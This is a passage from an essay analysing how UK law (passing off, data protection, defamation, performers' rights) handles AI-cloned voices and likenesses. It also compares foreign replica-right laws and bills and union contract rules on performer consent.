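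Passing off should be easier to prove for a cloned voice in an advertisement than for a picture on a T-shirt. If a star's voice recommends a product, the endorsement is in the words, and a court doesn't have to infer it from an image. The claim is weaker for a song, film or documentary, where the audience may not think anyone is endorsing anything. The government thinks passing off might still cover a replica sold as a famous person's authentic work, but no court has tested this.

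### How an AI label could defeat the claim

Birss barred Topshop from selling the Rihanna T-shirt without clearly telling customers that she had not approved it. Kitchin explained that Topshop acted unlawfully by misleading people, and that using her image was not unlawful in itself. A business can therefore profit from a resemblance without passing off if it tells customers the truth, so the March report calls it unclear whether an unauthorised song labelled as AI-generated would involve a misrepresentation. Bosher raises the same problem with the television comedy *Deep Fake Neighbour Wars*, which put celebrities' faces on other performers for an audience that knew they were imitations.

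A label that says only "AI-generated" should be a weaker defence than the notice Birss required. It tells listeners how the company made the voice but not whether the star agreed. Because some stars license clones of themselves, a listener could notice the label and still assume that the star had approved the script and been paid. Experiments on labels suggest that many other listeners would miss it altogether, and the court would consider what a substantial number of customers believed. An announcement that the star had nothing to do with the advertisement would be much more likely to defeat the claim.

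The government's two plans could therefore work against each other. If ministers made AI labels compulsory without changing anything else, they would give people who make unauthorised replicas a new argument in court.

### Data protection

Data protection law is more promising for the teacher, who has no goodwill. A recording of an identifiable living person's voice is personal data. Under the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, a company that uses such a recording needs a lawful reason and must generally tell the person what it is doing. The person can object, ask the company to delete the recording, complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), or sue for compensation.

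However, the company doesn't always need consent. Voice recordings can be biometric data, but the stricter rules for such data apply only when somebody uses it to identify a person uniquely, as the law firm RWK Goodman (2025) explains. A bank that checks customers' voices over the phone does this. A company making a synthetic advertisement arguably doesn't, and could claim a "legitimate interest" in using the recording. That claim would be hard to defend if a mattress company had secretly cloned a teacher's voice, but easier if a voice company had a signed contract. The law also has exemptions for purely personal activities and, in some circumstances, for journalism and art.

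Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voice actor, tried data protection law and met another obstacle. In 2021 she made recordings for ReadSpeaker, a Swedish technology firm. She says the firm told her they were for accessibility and e-learning software. Two years later a friend sent her a link to "Iona", a Scottish text-to-speech voice that ReadSpeaker was marketing. Potter was certain the voice was hers. In 2025 she read that ScotRail was using Iona for announcements on its trains, according to BBC News' *'Stop using my voice'*.

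Potter complained to the ICO, which replied that the case was outside its jurisdiction because ReadSpeaker controlled the data. RadioToday's *Gayanne Potter takes on AI over voice likeness rights* (2025) reports that she told a podcast the complaint would have to go to Sweden. Sweden applies the EU version of the same law, so Potter may have kept her rights, but she would have had to pursue them through a foreign regulator or the courts. ReadSpeaker said it had comprehensively dealt with her concerns several times through her lawyer. No court is known to have decided whether the firm did anything wrong.

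ScotRail initially said it had no plans to remove Iona. In December 2025 it launched a new AI voice based on one of its employees, Vannessa Sloan (Claridge, 2025, *ScotRail launches new AI announcer*). The bad publicity seems to have achieved more than the two years of dispute with ReadSpeaker did, although the change doesn't stop anyone else from using Iona.

### Defamation and misuse of private information

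Defamation covers false statements that cause serious harm to a living person's reputation, or are likely to. A replica can amount to such a statement if it shows someone doing or saying something they never did. The claimant has to prove serious harm with facts, and hurt feelings aren't enough. A replica used to advertise an ordinary mattress would rarely meet this test. One used in a fraudulent advertisement might, such as the fake video in which the consumer campaigner Martin Lewis seemed to promote an investment scheme. As with passing off, a clear label weakens the claim, because viewers who know a video is fake have less reason to think badly of the person in it.

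Bosher found no formal defamation action over a deepfake, and suggests the serious-harm test, the high cost and the anonymity of most posters as possible reasons. A court can order a website to disclose who posted something, but the claimant has to pay for that application before the main case begins. It is also uncertain whether the developer of a deepfake app counts as a publisher of what its users make.

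To claim for misuse of private information, a person must have had a reasonable expectation of privacy, which the court then weighs against freedom of expression. The claim could cover a replica that shows private events or intimate scenes, according to Harbottle & Lewis' *AI, deepfakes and the protection of personality rights*. English judges have accepted that false information can be private, so the fact that a scene never happened is not a complete defence. But the mattress advertisement reveals nothing private about anyone, and most cloned voices come from recordings that are already public.

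If the company had taken the voice from a hacked phone, the related claim of breach of confidence might apply. Michael Douglas and Catherine Zeta-Jones used it after a photographer secretly took pictures at their wedding. They won because the pictures were commercially valuable information that they had kept under control. Lord Hoffmann made clear that there was "no question of creating an 'image right'".

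### The Peter Cushing case

As of early December 2026, no British court appears to have ruled on an AI voice clone. The nearest recent judgment concerns Peter Cushing, who played Grand Moff Tarkin in the first *Star Wars* film and died in 1994. *Help us UK Supreme Court, you’re our only hope (for digital replicas)* (Jenkins, 2026) describes the judgment in detail. For *Rogue One* (2016), the film-makers digitally recreated Cushing's likeness over a performance by another actor, Guy Henry, with the permission of Cushing's estate.

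Tyburn Film Productions objected. In 1993 it had planned a television film with Cushing, who was ill, and had reached an agreement about finishing his part with doubles and special effects if necessary. Cushing and his production company also agreed that, if the film was never completed, they would not let anyone else recreate him in this way without Tyburn's consent. Tyburn never made the film. It sued Lucasfilm and another company, Lunak, for *unjust enrichment*, a claim to recover a benefit that someone has unfairly gained at the claimant's expense.

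The Court of Appeal struck the claim out. Tyburn could not identify anything of its own that had passed to the two companies, because any performers' rights or goodwill belonged to the estate. At most, the estate had broken a contract, and the court added that Tyburn should have accused the companies of inducing the estate to break it. An application to appeal to the Supreme Court came to light in February 2026.

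The case was about who could sell permission to recreate Cushing, so it gives little guidance on people who were copied without being asked. It does make it harder to turn a contractual veto over someone's likeness into a kind of property. Estates also have fewer claims than living people, because data protection and defamation law protect only the living. An estate relies mainly on performers' rights and passing off.

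### The mattress advertisement in three voices

The table assumes that the advertisement has a new script, doesn't name anyone and has no label.

| Claim | Film star | Little-known voice actor | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Fails; a studio probably owns any recordings the company copied | Fails; a client or publisher probably owns the recordings | Fails against the advertisement; possible claim over the copying of her video |
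| Performers' rights | Fail against the advertisement; possible claim over copied recordings if she kept her rights | Same as the star | Fail |
| Moral rights | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Registered trade mark | Only if the advertisement uses a phrase she has registered | Almost certainly has none | Has none |
| Passing off | Strong if listeners recognise her | Weak | Fails |
| Data protection | Good but largely untested | Good but largely untested | Good but largely untested |
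| Defamation | Fails unless the product is disreputable | Same, unless clients think she broke a promise to a rival brand | Fails unless the product is disreputable |
| Misuse of private information | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The star could probably get the advertisement withdrawn. The law firm Taylor Wessing argues that "things are not so bleak" for celebrities under UK law, mainly because of passing off, and that seems right on these facts. Damages would be less certain. According to the law firm Swan Turton, Laddie based the damages in Irvine's case on a reasonable endorsement fee and set them at only £2,000 because the promotion was small.

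The voice actor may have goodwill too, but mostly among the agencies that hire her. In *Sutherland v V2 Music Ltd*, a 2002 case about a funk band called Liberty 1, Laddie said that passing off protects small businesses as much as large ones, but that a reputation can be too small to support a claim. The greater difficulty is that people buying mattresses don't know who she is, so the voice can't make them think she recommends the product. She might do better against a company that sold her cloned voice to agencies, because they are her own customers. Brady's *'AI stole my voice'* reports that Potter has voiced advertisements for Apple and B&Q, and RadioToday reports that several of her clients and colleagues assumed Iona was her. A voice actor could lose work through that kind of confusion.

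The teacher depends almost entirely on data protection law. To use it, she has to find out about the advertisement and show that the voice came from her video. If the mattress company bought a ready-made synthetic voice, it may never have held a recording of her, and she would have to trace the supplier, which might be abroad.

### Whether existing law would be enough if people enforced it

Film and television producers and technology companies generally told the government's 2024–25 consultation that existing law gives people enough control if it is properly enforced. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American studios, warned that even a narrow new law "risks inadvertently chilling the fundamental right to freedom of expression", including parody. The producers' group Pact also cautioned against new legislation and preferred strong transparency rules for AI training.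 Some technology companies wanted the government to study the complaints people already make under current law before adding to it.

Many of these companies make or use replicas, so they have an interest in the outcome, but their argument has some merit. Judges extended passing off to false endorsements without new legislation, and they might extend it to cloned voices if somebody brought a case. In the government's meetings with creators' and producers' groups, participants said people were making some use of the GDPR but little use of other existing laws. There may be few judgments because the law is inadequate, or only because few people have tried to use it.

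Performers' groups say people don't sue because they can't afford to. CMS agrees that passing off claims are expensive and likely to be available only to the very famous. In 2003 the Court of Appeal raised Irvine's damages to £25,000. TalkSport also had to contribute £250,000 towards his legal costs, ten times the damages, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. England has since set up a cheaper court for intellectual property cases, with a small-claims track for disputes worth up to £10,000, so a similar case might now cost much less. Still, a voice actor who usually earns £500 for an advertisement could expect damages of about that amount, and few people would risk a lawsuit for it.

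Proof is also difficult, because a performer can be sure that a synthetic voice is theirs, as Potter was, but be unable to see which recordings went into it. Even with clear evidence, a performer who has transferred their rights depends on a producer or record label to sue. Those who own the rights can also find them hard to enforce. Warner Music and Sony Music told the government that people had uploaded several thousand unauthorised clones of their artists' voices to streaming services, and that takedown notices had worked only some of the time.

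The union Equity overstated the case when it wrote in its November open letter, published as Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*, that "there are no protections in place" against replicas. The accompanying petition makes the more accurate criticism that nobody enforces copyright and data protection law properly. In the consultation, the British Equity Collecting Society, which collects payments for actors, made the more specific request for an "adequately resourced" ICO.

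A better-funded regulator would help the teacher more than almost anything else in existing law, because she could complain without paying a lawyer. It would do less for a singer whose cloned voice appears on a new song clearly labelled as AI. The song copies no recording, deceives nobody and reveals nothing private, and its maker might claim the exemption for art. The singer might have no claim at all, however well the authorities enforced the present law.

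## What a new right over voice and likeness could contain

Parliament could give that singer a claim by creating a new right, but nobody in government has outlined one. In its March report, the UK government promises only to consider a digital replica right or a wider personality right. The choice between those names matters less than the details. The singer, the teacher in the mattress advertisement and a comedian who wants to mock the prime minister would fare very differently depending on who holds the right, which acts infringe it, whether the holder can sell it, how long it lasts and what it exempts.

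### Laws and bills in other countries

Most American states have a *right of publicity*, which lets people control commercial uses of their identity. Macfarlanes' *Protect yourself at all times* points out that claimants don't have to prove that customers were confused about who was behind a product, or register anything in advance. Rihanna's case against Topshop would have been much shorter under such a right. But Bosher notes that these rights usually cover only advertising, merchandise and other commercial uses, and that many states require the claimant's identity to have commercial value. The teacher would often fail to meet the commercial value requirement. The US Copyright Office has therefore recommended a federal right for everyone, whether or not their identity has commercial value.

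Tennessee's ELVIS Act, passed in March 2024 and in force since that July, extended the state's existing right to cover AI by defining a person's voice to include a simulation of it. California's AB 1836, in force since January 2025, protects only the dead. Its companion, AB 2602, deals with performers' contracts.

In the US, the NO FAKES Act would create a federal right over voice and likeness. Senators introduced it in 2024 and again in April 2025. The bill is before the Senate Judiciary Committee and has OpenAI's backing, according to Freiberger's *16,000 SAG-AFTRA Members Demand Congress Crack Down on AI Fakes*. It had still not passed in the second half of November 2026, when Bryan Lourd, head of the talent agency CAA, argued for it in The New York Times, as Inquisitr reports. If it hasn't passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce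 it.

Denmark has proposed adding two rights to its law on *neighbouring rights*, the copyright-like rights held by performers, producers and broadcasters. One would let performers control digital replicas of their performances, and the other would protect the general public. It is unclear whether either is now law. Onwurah's briefing for her September bill says Denmark has "granted" people "full ownership rights" over their likeness, and in June Clifford Chance listed Denmark among countries with statutory provisions on personality rights. But neither gives the date of a new Act, and the UK government's March report still described both rights as proposals. "Ownership" is also a strong word for a power to stop others from publishing replicas. The Netherlands has proposed a similar right for the general public, which the March report covers in one sentence.

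| Model | Status in early December 2026 | Who is protected | What it covers | After death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish proposal | Proposed in March; later claims that it is law are unconfirmed | Performers and the general public | Making realistic replicas available to others | 50 years in the 2025 draft |
| Dutch proposal | Proposed in March; no later change confirmed | The general public | Digital replicas | Term not in the March report |
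| NO FAKES bill (US) | In committee | Everyone | Publishing highly realistic computer-generated replicas | 10 years, renewable up to 70 |
| ELVIS Act (Tennessee) | In force | Everyone | Unauthorised use of a name, photograph, voice or likeness | At least 10 years, and longer while commercial use continues |
| AB 1836 (California) | In force | Dead people whose identity had commercial value | Replicas in films, programmes and sound recordings | 70 years |

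Guernsey has had an image right since 2012. It covers voice, face, silhouette and mannerisms, but only for people who register. They can then license or sell the right. Bosher cites another researcher, Perot, who objects that requiring registration makes it harder for people to protect themselves. A schoolteacher, for example, is unlikely to register their voice before someone clones it.

### What the right protects and who holds it

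A narrow right would cover only a recognisable face or voice. Equity wants to add mannerisms and movement. This would help an actor if a studio copied their walk for an artificial character with a different face. It would also bring the law closer to restricting what performers have always borrowed from one another. If Charlie Chaplin had held such a right over his walk, many comedians would have needed his permission to imitate it.

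The Bombay High Court went further still when the Bollywood singer Arijit Singh sued over clones of his voice. According to Bosher, it recognised protection for his vocal style and technique, and even for caricatures of him. Some respondents to the UK's 2024–25 consultation also wanted protection for artistic style. The Association of Photographers complained that people can use "in the style of" prompts to produce hundreds of imitations and sell them. Others in the government's working group thought imitation of style was a different problem from deepfakes of individuals. That distinction seems right, because a photographer's use of light is part of her work rather than her identity, and a right over style would restrict human students as well as machines.

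Legislators also have to decide how a claimant proves that a replica is of them. The test could be whether people recognise the claimant in the result, or whether somebody made the replica from the claimant's recordings. The NO FAKES bill and the ELVIS Act use the recognition test. That test would help Gayanne Potter, the Scottish voice actor whose clients thought a train company's synthetic voice was hers, because she wouldn't have to find out which recordings went into it. It would do less for the teacher, whose voice only her family, colleagues and pupils would know. It also causes a problem when two people naturally sound alike.

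Who should hold the right is a more political question. India's version belongs to celebrities, and a British right for performers alone would also leave the teacher out. A right for everyone, however, would affect far more ordinary speech, because anyone shown in a joke video could have a claim. Denmark's proposal and Equity's plan both deal with this by separating two interests. Under Equity's plan, as Inquisitr describes it, professional performers would have a property right that they could license for agreed uses and periods, while everyone could object to unauthorised replicas and false attribution. Authors and film directors already have a claim against people who falsely credit them with a work, and the plan would give performers one too.

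### Which acts infringe it and who is liable

A right can apply when somebody makes a replica, when they publish it, or only when they use it commercially. If it covers only commercial use, a mattress company that clones a teacher's voice for an advert is liable, but a stranger who clones her to humiliate her is not. If it covers making a replica, a teenager who clones a friend's voice for fun breaks the law even if nobody else hears it. Denmark's proposal covers publication, which leaves most private experiments alone but means a person can't act against a clone until somebody publishes it.

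Some consultation respondents thought the person who uses an AI tool should be liable, not the company that develops it. Bosher wants the rules to cover everyone who makes, possesses or shares an unauthorised deepfake, as well as the platforms, websites and apps involved. Google argues that this would discourage developers from designing creative tools, because they could be held liable as co-creators of whatever users make.

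The ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES bill both limit developers' liability to tools made mainly for producing unauthorised replicas. The developer of a site that offers clones of fifty named singers would be liable, but the developer of a general voice generator probably wouldn't be, even if someone used it to make an unauthorised replica. The NO FAKES bill also protects people who pass on a replica without knowing that it is unauthorised. Without this protection, someone who shared a clip they believed was genuine could be liable.

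### What a court could award

The obvious remedy is a court order to stop using the replica. Getting one requires a lawsuit, and damages based on an ordinary licence fee would rarely cover the cost of suing for a little-known voice actor.

American laws often set a minimum instead. Under AB 1836 an estate can claim $10,000 or its actual losses, whichever is greater. The 2025 text of the NO FAKES bill sets $5,000 per work for an individual who infringes the right and $25,000 for a company that isn't an online service. Sums that large would make the voice actor's claim worth bringing, and she wouldn't have to use her accounts to show what the clone cost her.

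These damages would also apply to people who can't afford them. Under the NO FAKES bill, a student who posted ten unauthorised songs in a star's voice would owe at least $50,000, even if they made no money, unless an exemption applied. Parliament could borrow a more flexible rule from UK copyright law, which lets a judge add to ordinary damages when the infringement was flagrant or the defendant profited from it. Claimants would be less certain of the amount, but the mattress company would pay more than the student.

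### Whether performers can sell the right

People who want a new right disagree most sharply about whether it should be *assignable*, meaning the holder could transfer it outright to another person or company. According to the March report, some performers asked for control they could not assign, while organisations that represent performers commercially often said any new right should be assignable.

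A new right could be made unassignable, so that people could permit particular uses of their voice or likeness but couldn't sign away the power to decide. If the right could be assigned, a singer might sign it over to her label in her first recording contract. After she moved to another company, the old label could still release new songs in her cloned voice and stop her from licensing a clone to anyone else. She would have no claim, because the right would no longer be hers. Creators' representatives told the government that companies were already relying on contracts from before the AI era to use people's voices and images, and that performers often have too little bargaining power to object.

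Companies have practical reasons for wanting the right to be transferable. A record label that owned the right could pursue every clone of its artists on streaming services without involving the singer each time. Investors in a film that depends on a replica want assurance that nobody can withdraw permission partway through. Some performers might also prefer one large payment now to licence fees that may never come.

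Tennessee made its right freely assignable. The NO FAKES bill would not let people assign the right while they are alive, but they could license it for up to ten years, or five if they are under 18, and the licence would have to describe the intended uses. A label with an exclusive recording contract could also sue over clones of its artist. British record labels told the government that they supported the bill, so they may accept not owning the right outright, as long as they can get exclusive licences and sue infringers.

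A ban on assignment achieves little if the law still allows a perpetual, exclusive licence for every purpose. Performers' existing moral rights have a similar weakness, because a company with enough bargaining power can insist on a waiver. Bosher therefore proposes an unwaivable right. She also suggests a compulsory payment to the performer for any transfer, so she doesn't seem to rule out transfers. It isn't clear how much a company would gain from paying for a transfer if the performer could still object afterwards. Parliament would at least have to distinguish a waiver from ordinary consent, or a dubbing studio could never rely on an actor's permission.

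Old contracts create another difficulty. In 2024 a group of MPs and peers interested in music called for a personality right, and lawyers quoted in Simkins' *APPG on Music report calls for new UK 'personality right'* warned that artists' contracts with labels would need scrutiny to see who would hold the new right. Many entertainment contracts transfer all rights, including ones that don't exist yet. Without a rule on this, some performers could lose an assignable right to a label or studio the day it came into force. Parliament could prevent that by recognising only transfers that people agree to after the law takes effect and that explicitly mention digital replicas.

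### How long it lasts after death

Equity wants protection to continue after death, though not necessarily for ever. If the right ended at death, a studio could start making new films with an actor's replica as soon as the actor died, whereas a permanent right would mean that someone owned even the voices of people who died centuries ago, if those voices could be reconstructed.

Bosher proposes 70 years, the same as copyright in a novel. She reasons that copyright protects work bearing its author's personal touch, and that a personality must bear its owner's touch to be distinct from anyone else's. The comparison is strained, because people don't choose their vocal cords the way an author chooses words. Her argument that people would expect the same term is stronger, and a single term would be simpler for estates that manage both kinds of right.

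The choice would have mattered for *Rogue One*, which used the likeness of Peter Cushing, who died in 1994. A 70-year right would run until 2064, so the filmmakers would have needed his estate's permission, which they did obtain. Under the NO FAKES formula, the right would have expired in 2004, twelve years before the film came out, unless the estate had kept licensing his likeness and renewed it. That formula frees the likenesses of people whose heirs aren't using them, but it also rewards heirs for commercialising a dead relative, because families who would rather leave him in peace lose their veto sooner.

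Heirs may also refuse permission for reasons the dead person wouldn't have shared. For example, the grandson of a politician who enjoyed being mocked could sue satirists decades after the politician's death. A shorter term would limit this, as would a rule that lets people state their wishes in a will.

### Positions in the UK

In meetings with the government, representatives of creators, rights holders, production companies and collecting societies supported a personality right more than any other reform. The March report says that all the representatives of "creators, right holders and trade bodies" thought current law was insufficient. But in the written responses, film and television producers generally said that existing law was enough, and the report doesn't explain the difference.

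Equity asked in the consultation for new image rights and stronger performers' and moral rights. The Morning Star reports that Equity's members passed a conference motion for a "regime of personality rights", and Bosher cites an Equity figure that 93% of members favour new protection against AI reproductions of their performances. The Council of Music Makers, which represents songwriters, musicians and other music creators, preferred a digital replica right. It mentioned misuse and false endorsement, but also the chance for artists to earn money from replicas of themselves.

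Parliamentary committees have also called for reform without settling the details. A Commons committee said there was an urgent need to write image rights into law. The Lords committee's report recommended new protections against unauthorised replicas, but Ashfords' *AI, copyright and digital replicas* notes that the report did not set out exactly how they should work.

The Motion Picture Association (MPA) and Pact cautioned against new legislation. The technology trade body techUK asked for a balanced and tailored approach, and Anthropic said new rules should "avoid overbreadth that impedes new creativity and expression". Neither statement rules out a narrow replica right. OpenAI said that existing law could already deal with unauthorised replicas but that targeted legislation might fill any gaps.

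Several organisations wanted more evidence first. Creative UK suggested research into how replicas affect creators and where current law falls short, and the legal scholar Mathilde Pavis proposed mapping the whole "digital replica economy". The British Copyright Council was concerned that a badly designed right could upset agreements between unions and producers, who already negotiate many of these questions.

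Some of the companies that oppose a British right have supported an American one. The MPA endorsed the NO FAKES bill when senators introduced it in 2024, and YouTube backed the 2025 version, although its owner, Google, told the British government that a personality right would threaten free expression. These positions are compatible if the companies object to a broad right but can accept a narrow one with detailed exemptions and limits on their own liability. They also have a stronger reason to want a new law in the United States, where a federal right could replace the different rules they now have to follow in almost every state. Britain has no such variation in local laws.

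### Onwurah's bill

Chi Onwurah introduced the Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill on 9 September 2026. In an earlier briefing, she had promised a ban covering deepfakes and likenesses, with consent judged by the standard that data protection law sets for sensitive information such as health records.

The bill that Parliament recorded is narrower. The long title of UK Parliament's *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (2026), which formally states the bill's purpose, refers to software that uses personal data to model a person's "preferences or behaviours", but not to voice, image or likeness. A bill's contents have to fit its long title, so this one would be an unlikely route to a general right over replicas. It fits the main complaint in Onwurah's *Dame Chi Onwurah MP brings to Parliament a ground-breaking bill* (2026) that technology companies build hidden models of people to target and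 exploit them, which a company can do without copying anyone's face.

UK Parliament listed the bill's second reading for Friday 13 November. Backbench bills compete for time on Fridays, and many get no debate. Howse (2026) judged in *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker says* that the bill was unlikely to become law without the government's support.

### Equity's letter and Bosher's petition

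In an open letter of 30 November, Equity asks Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, for rights that would let every person, "whether performer, politician or member of the public", prevent malicious replicas of their voice, mannerisms, movements or likeness. The letter does not cover whether these rights could be transferred, what would happen to them after death, or what exemptions would apply, so its signatories share an aim but may disagree about what the law should say.

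Reports of how many people signed vary widely. The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026) gives 5,000 Equity members, while Bryant (2026), in *Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet Urge UK Government to Combat AI Deepfakes*, gives more than 6,000 people. Inquisitr says The Guardian counted more than two dozen, presumably the famous names. The signing page on Megaphone UK logged the 5,000th signature on 25 November, five days before the letter made the news, so a total above 6,000 by the evening of the 30th is plausible. However, the page invites both members and "supporters" of the union to sign, so the total doesn't show how many performers signed. It is also unclear how many performers signed the American letter for the NO FAKES bill. No Film School's *16,000+ Actors Sign SAG-AFTRA Letter Demanding Congress Pass the NO FAKES Act* describes all the signatories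 as performers, but Freiberger says they include students and parents.

Nandy is not known to have answered the letter. Her department promised the consultation by the end of the year and said it would look at ways to safeguard image rights "while protecting legitimate innovation", a phrase Kendall used in March.

In the same week, Bosher launched a petition for new personality rights. Noizii's *UK Petition Launched for Personality Rights Protection* (2026) summarises its demand as a "publicity right", which usually means a right over commercial uses. Bosher's paper proposes a broader right that everyone would automatically have over their voice, image, name and likeness, including against non-commercial uses. The difference may only be loose wording, but the narrower right would not cover most victims of abuse.

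### Free expression

The MPA objects that even a law aimed only at unauthorised replicas could discourage lawful storytelling and parody. Bosher replies that copyright also restricts what people may publish, and that Parliament could balance a new right with exceptions, as it does with copyright. Exceptions help, but a film-maker has to be confident that one applies before spending money on a scene, and a cautious lawyer or insurer may still advise cutting it. How serious the problem is depends on the type of work.

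**Parody.** An exception for parody and satire would protect, for example, a comedy programme in which a realistic replica of the chancellor sings about tax rises. Denmark's proposal has a generous exception, which also covers caricature, pastiche and criticism of the powerful or of society. It does not apply if the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests.

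It is unclear what happens when somebody cuts ten seconds from the sketch and posts them as news. The programme-makers should be safe and the person who reposts the clip should not, but a platform that receives a complaint may be unable to tell the two versions apart. Courts would also have to decide whether a joke must be about the person imitated. *Deep Fake Neighbour Wars* showed celebrities as squabbling neighbours, which made fun of fame in general more than of anything those celebrities had done. Freiberger reports that Public Knowledge, an American digital rights group, has warned that the current NO FAKES draft could suppress satire despite its exemption for it.

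**Biographical film.** A replica right wouldn't affect a film in which an actor plays Margaret Thatcher, because the film uses no digital replica, but a broad personality right might. If the producers replaced the actor with an AI copy of Thatcher, they would need an exception under either right. AB 1836 and the NO FAKES bill exempt documentary, historical and biographical works that show people as themselves, even with some fiction, unless the audience would mistake the result for a genuine recording.

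That exemption wouldn't have excused the makers of the documentary that used Stephen Fry's cloned voice, because he was its narrator, not its subject. It wouldn't cover *Rogue One* either, since Cushing was playing a character. For true biographies, people disagree partly about how much a film can invent. Almost every biographical film contains private conversations that nobody recorded, and these may be more damaging when presented in the subject's real face and voice. People also disagree about the effect on jobs, because a studio could use the exemption to avoid paying either the person portrayed or the actor who would otherwise have played them. Equity would be unlikely to accept that.

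Bosher proposes adopting copyright law's exceptions for news reporting, criticism, review and quotation. The news exception should be enough to let a broadcaster show a fake video of a politician to explain that it is fake.

Those exceptions mostly cover the use of existing material, and they fit less well when a journalist creates a new replica. For example, a reporter might use a replica of a minister's voice to read out the minister's leaked emails. The words are real and important, but the minister never spoke them, and a quotation exception doesn't obviously extend to the voice. Parliament could require a clear label in such cases. French criminal law already does something similar, because its ban on publishing AI-made replicas without consent doesn't apply if the content is obviously artificial or labelled as artificial. An exemption for labelled replicas would suit the leaked emails,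 but it would be much too wide as a general rule, since anyone could clone a singer's voice and avoid liability by labelling it.

**The soundalike singer.** Some singers imitate Elvis for a living, and others naturally sound like someone famous. Limiting the right to computer-generated replicas, as the NO FAKES bill does, protects both when they sing in their own voices. The ELVIS Act is less clear, because it covers a "simulation" of a voice without requiring that a machine made it. American courts have sometimes ruled against companies that hired human imitators. After Bette Midler refused to sing in a Ford commercial, Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. In *Midler v Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the appeals court held that deliberately imitating a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product could be unlawful.

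The harder case is an AI voice made from a soundalike. In September 2023 OpenAI released a ChatGPT voice called Sky, and by May 2024 many people thought it sounded like Scarlett Johansson. According to The A.V. Club, she had turned down the company's request to use her voice. OpenAI withdrew Sky that month after her lawyers contacted it, but said it had recorded a different actress speaking in her natural voice. If so, a right based on whether people recognise a voice could let Johansson stop that actress from licensing her own. A right based on the source of the recordings would avoid this, but a company that a star turned down could then hire a soundalike and clone the soundalike's voice instead.

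Parliament could exempt a voice that comes from a consenting person unless the company set out to imitate someone else. Evidence that the claimant had already turned down an offer, as in Midler's case, would then count heavily against the company. Many claimants would have no such evidence, and an unknown voice actor is unlikely to have received an offer at all.

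## How performers give consent in their contracts

A new right would have to allow for consent, or nobody could license an audiobook narrator's voice or a younger version of a film star. Its value to performers would depend on what the law accepted as consent. An actor might approve one scene after reading a description of it, or might sign a contract on the morning of the shoot that gives away every future use of their face. UK law makes little distinction between the two. The most detailed rules are in union agreements, especially those of SAG-AFTRA, the American union for screen actors.

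### From the scan to the deleted file

A production usually copies a performer's face or body by photographing them inside a ring of cameras and building a 3D model from the pictures. A company copies a voice by recording the performer reading aloud or by using recordings it already has.

Performers often have little choice about agreeing to a digital replica. When members asked whether a producer could refuse to hire someone who wouldn't agree to one, SAG-AFTRA replied that "the short answer is yes". After its 2023 strike, the union mainly won performers a right to notice. The resulting agreement, SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), requires a producer to tell performers about a scan at least 48 hours beforehand, or when it hires them if that is later. Performers must also sign or initial their consent separately.

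Members of the actors' union approved a new four-year agreement in June 2026, with more than 90% in favour on a turnout of about 19% (Dalton, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026). Producers must now have a business reason for a scan, but they don't have to volunteer it (Association of Talent Agents, *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement*, 2026). The new terms also cover replicas that studios make from ordinary film footage. The 2023 definition had required the performer's "physical participation", so a studio could have argued that it didn't cover a replica made without a scan.

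The performer's consent has to include a "reasonably specific description" of how the producer will use the replica. This key phrase is vague. "Background in the festival scene" would surely qualify and "any scene" surely wouldn't, but it is unclear how much detail is enough between those extremes. The producer needs no further consent if the scene stays substantially as scripted or performed. A studio could therefore have rewritten the script after the shoot and then used the replica to match it. Since the 2026 agreement, only a script that the performer received by their last day on the scene counts.

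Some uses did not require consent. Studios could use a replica to dub an actor into another language without asking, and will need consent for this only on films that start shooting from July 2027. Under terms that SAG-AFTRA negotiated for recording artists, a record label needs the artist's consent to release a track containing a replica of their voice.

Training AI models is a separate use of recordings, and performers can easily miss it. A company may train a model on one narrator's recordings to reproduce her voice. It may also combine them with thousands of others to train a general model, which might never sound like her but could still take work from her. A rule about replicas wouldn't cover that second use. SAG-AFTRA left the question of consent to training open in 2023, and told members in its *Instagram Live Q & A on AI* that it could revisit the issue if the courts and the copyright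 office found that training required consent. Under the 2026 agreement, a producer that sells an outside company a licence to train a publicly available AI system on performances must notify the union and discuss the licence if asked. Performers can't veto the licence, and the duty doesn't cover models that the producer trains for itself.

When a replica replaces work that an actor would have done in person, the 2023 agreement generally requires the producer to pay for the days saved. If an actor earns $2,000 a day and works for one day, and the replica appears in scenes that would have taken four more, the actor should receive another $8,000. However, the producer estimates the number of days, and owes nothing extra if the original fee would have covered them. The union's video game agreement makes pay easier to check. Employers must report within 90 days of a game's release which characters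 used replicas and how they calculated the pay, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*.

The producer normally owns the finished replica but needs the performer's consent to use it. In a 2024 bulletin for members, *A.I. Digital Replicas*, SAG-AFTRA acknowledged that the 2023 agreement had no rules on storage, but assured them that anyone who bought a bankrupt studio's files would still need their consent. In 2026 the union nevertheless negotiated an explicit rule that a producer stays responsible after selling a replica, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same obligations in writing. Producers must now also give access only to people with a legitimate business need and take commercially reasonable steps against unauthorised copying.

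The talent agents' summary mentions no duty to delete a replica. Deletion would be hard to verify, since effects contractors may hold copies. Deleting the original scan or recording doesn't delete any model trained on it. The company can delete a model of one person's voice, but it can't reliably remove one person's contribution from a general model without retraining it. Performers who care about deletion need to agree terms before training starts. They should also state whether their consent ends when they die, because under the 2023 agreement it continues unless they limit it.

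### Contracts signed before generative AI

Companies hold decades of recordings that performers made under contracts that don't mention AI. Many of these contracts give the producer all rights in the performer's work, for ever, in every medium that exists or may be invented later. A company can argue that a replica is one of those later inventions. The performer can reply that the contract covers the performance she gave, not a new one in her cloned voice.

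English courts interpret a contract by asking what its words would have meant to a reasonable person who knew the circumstances when the parties signed it. This should help a narrator who signed in 2005, when few people could have imagined an AI reading new books in her voice. But if her contract expressly covers future technology, that wording helps the company, and the outcome is hard to predict.

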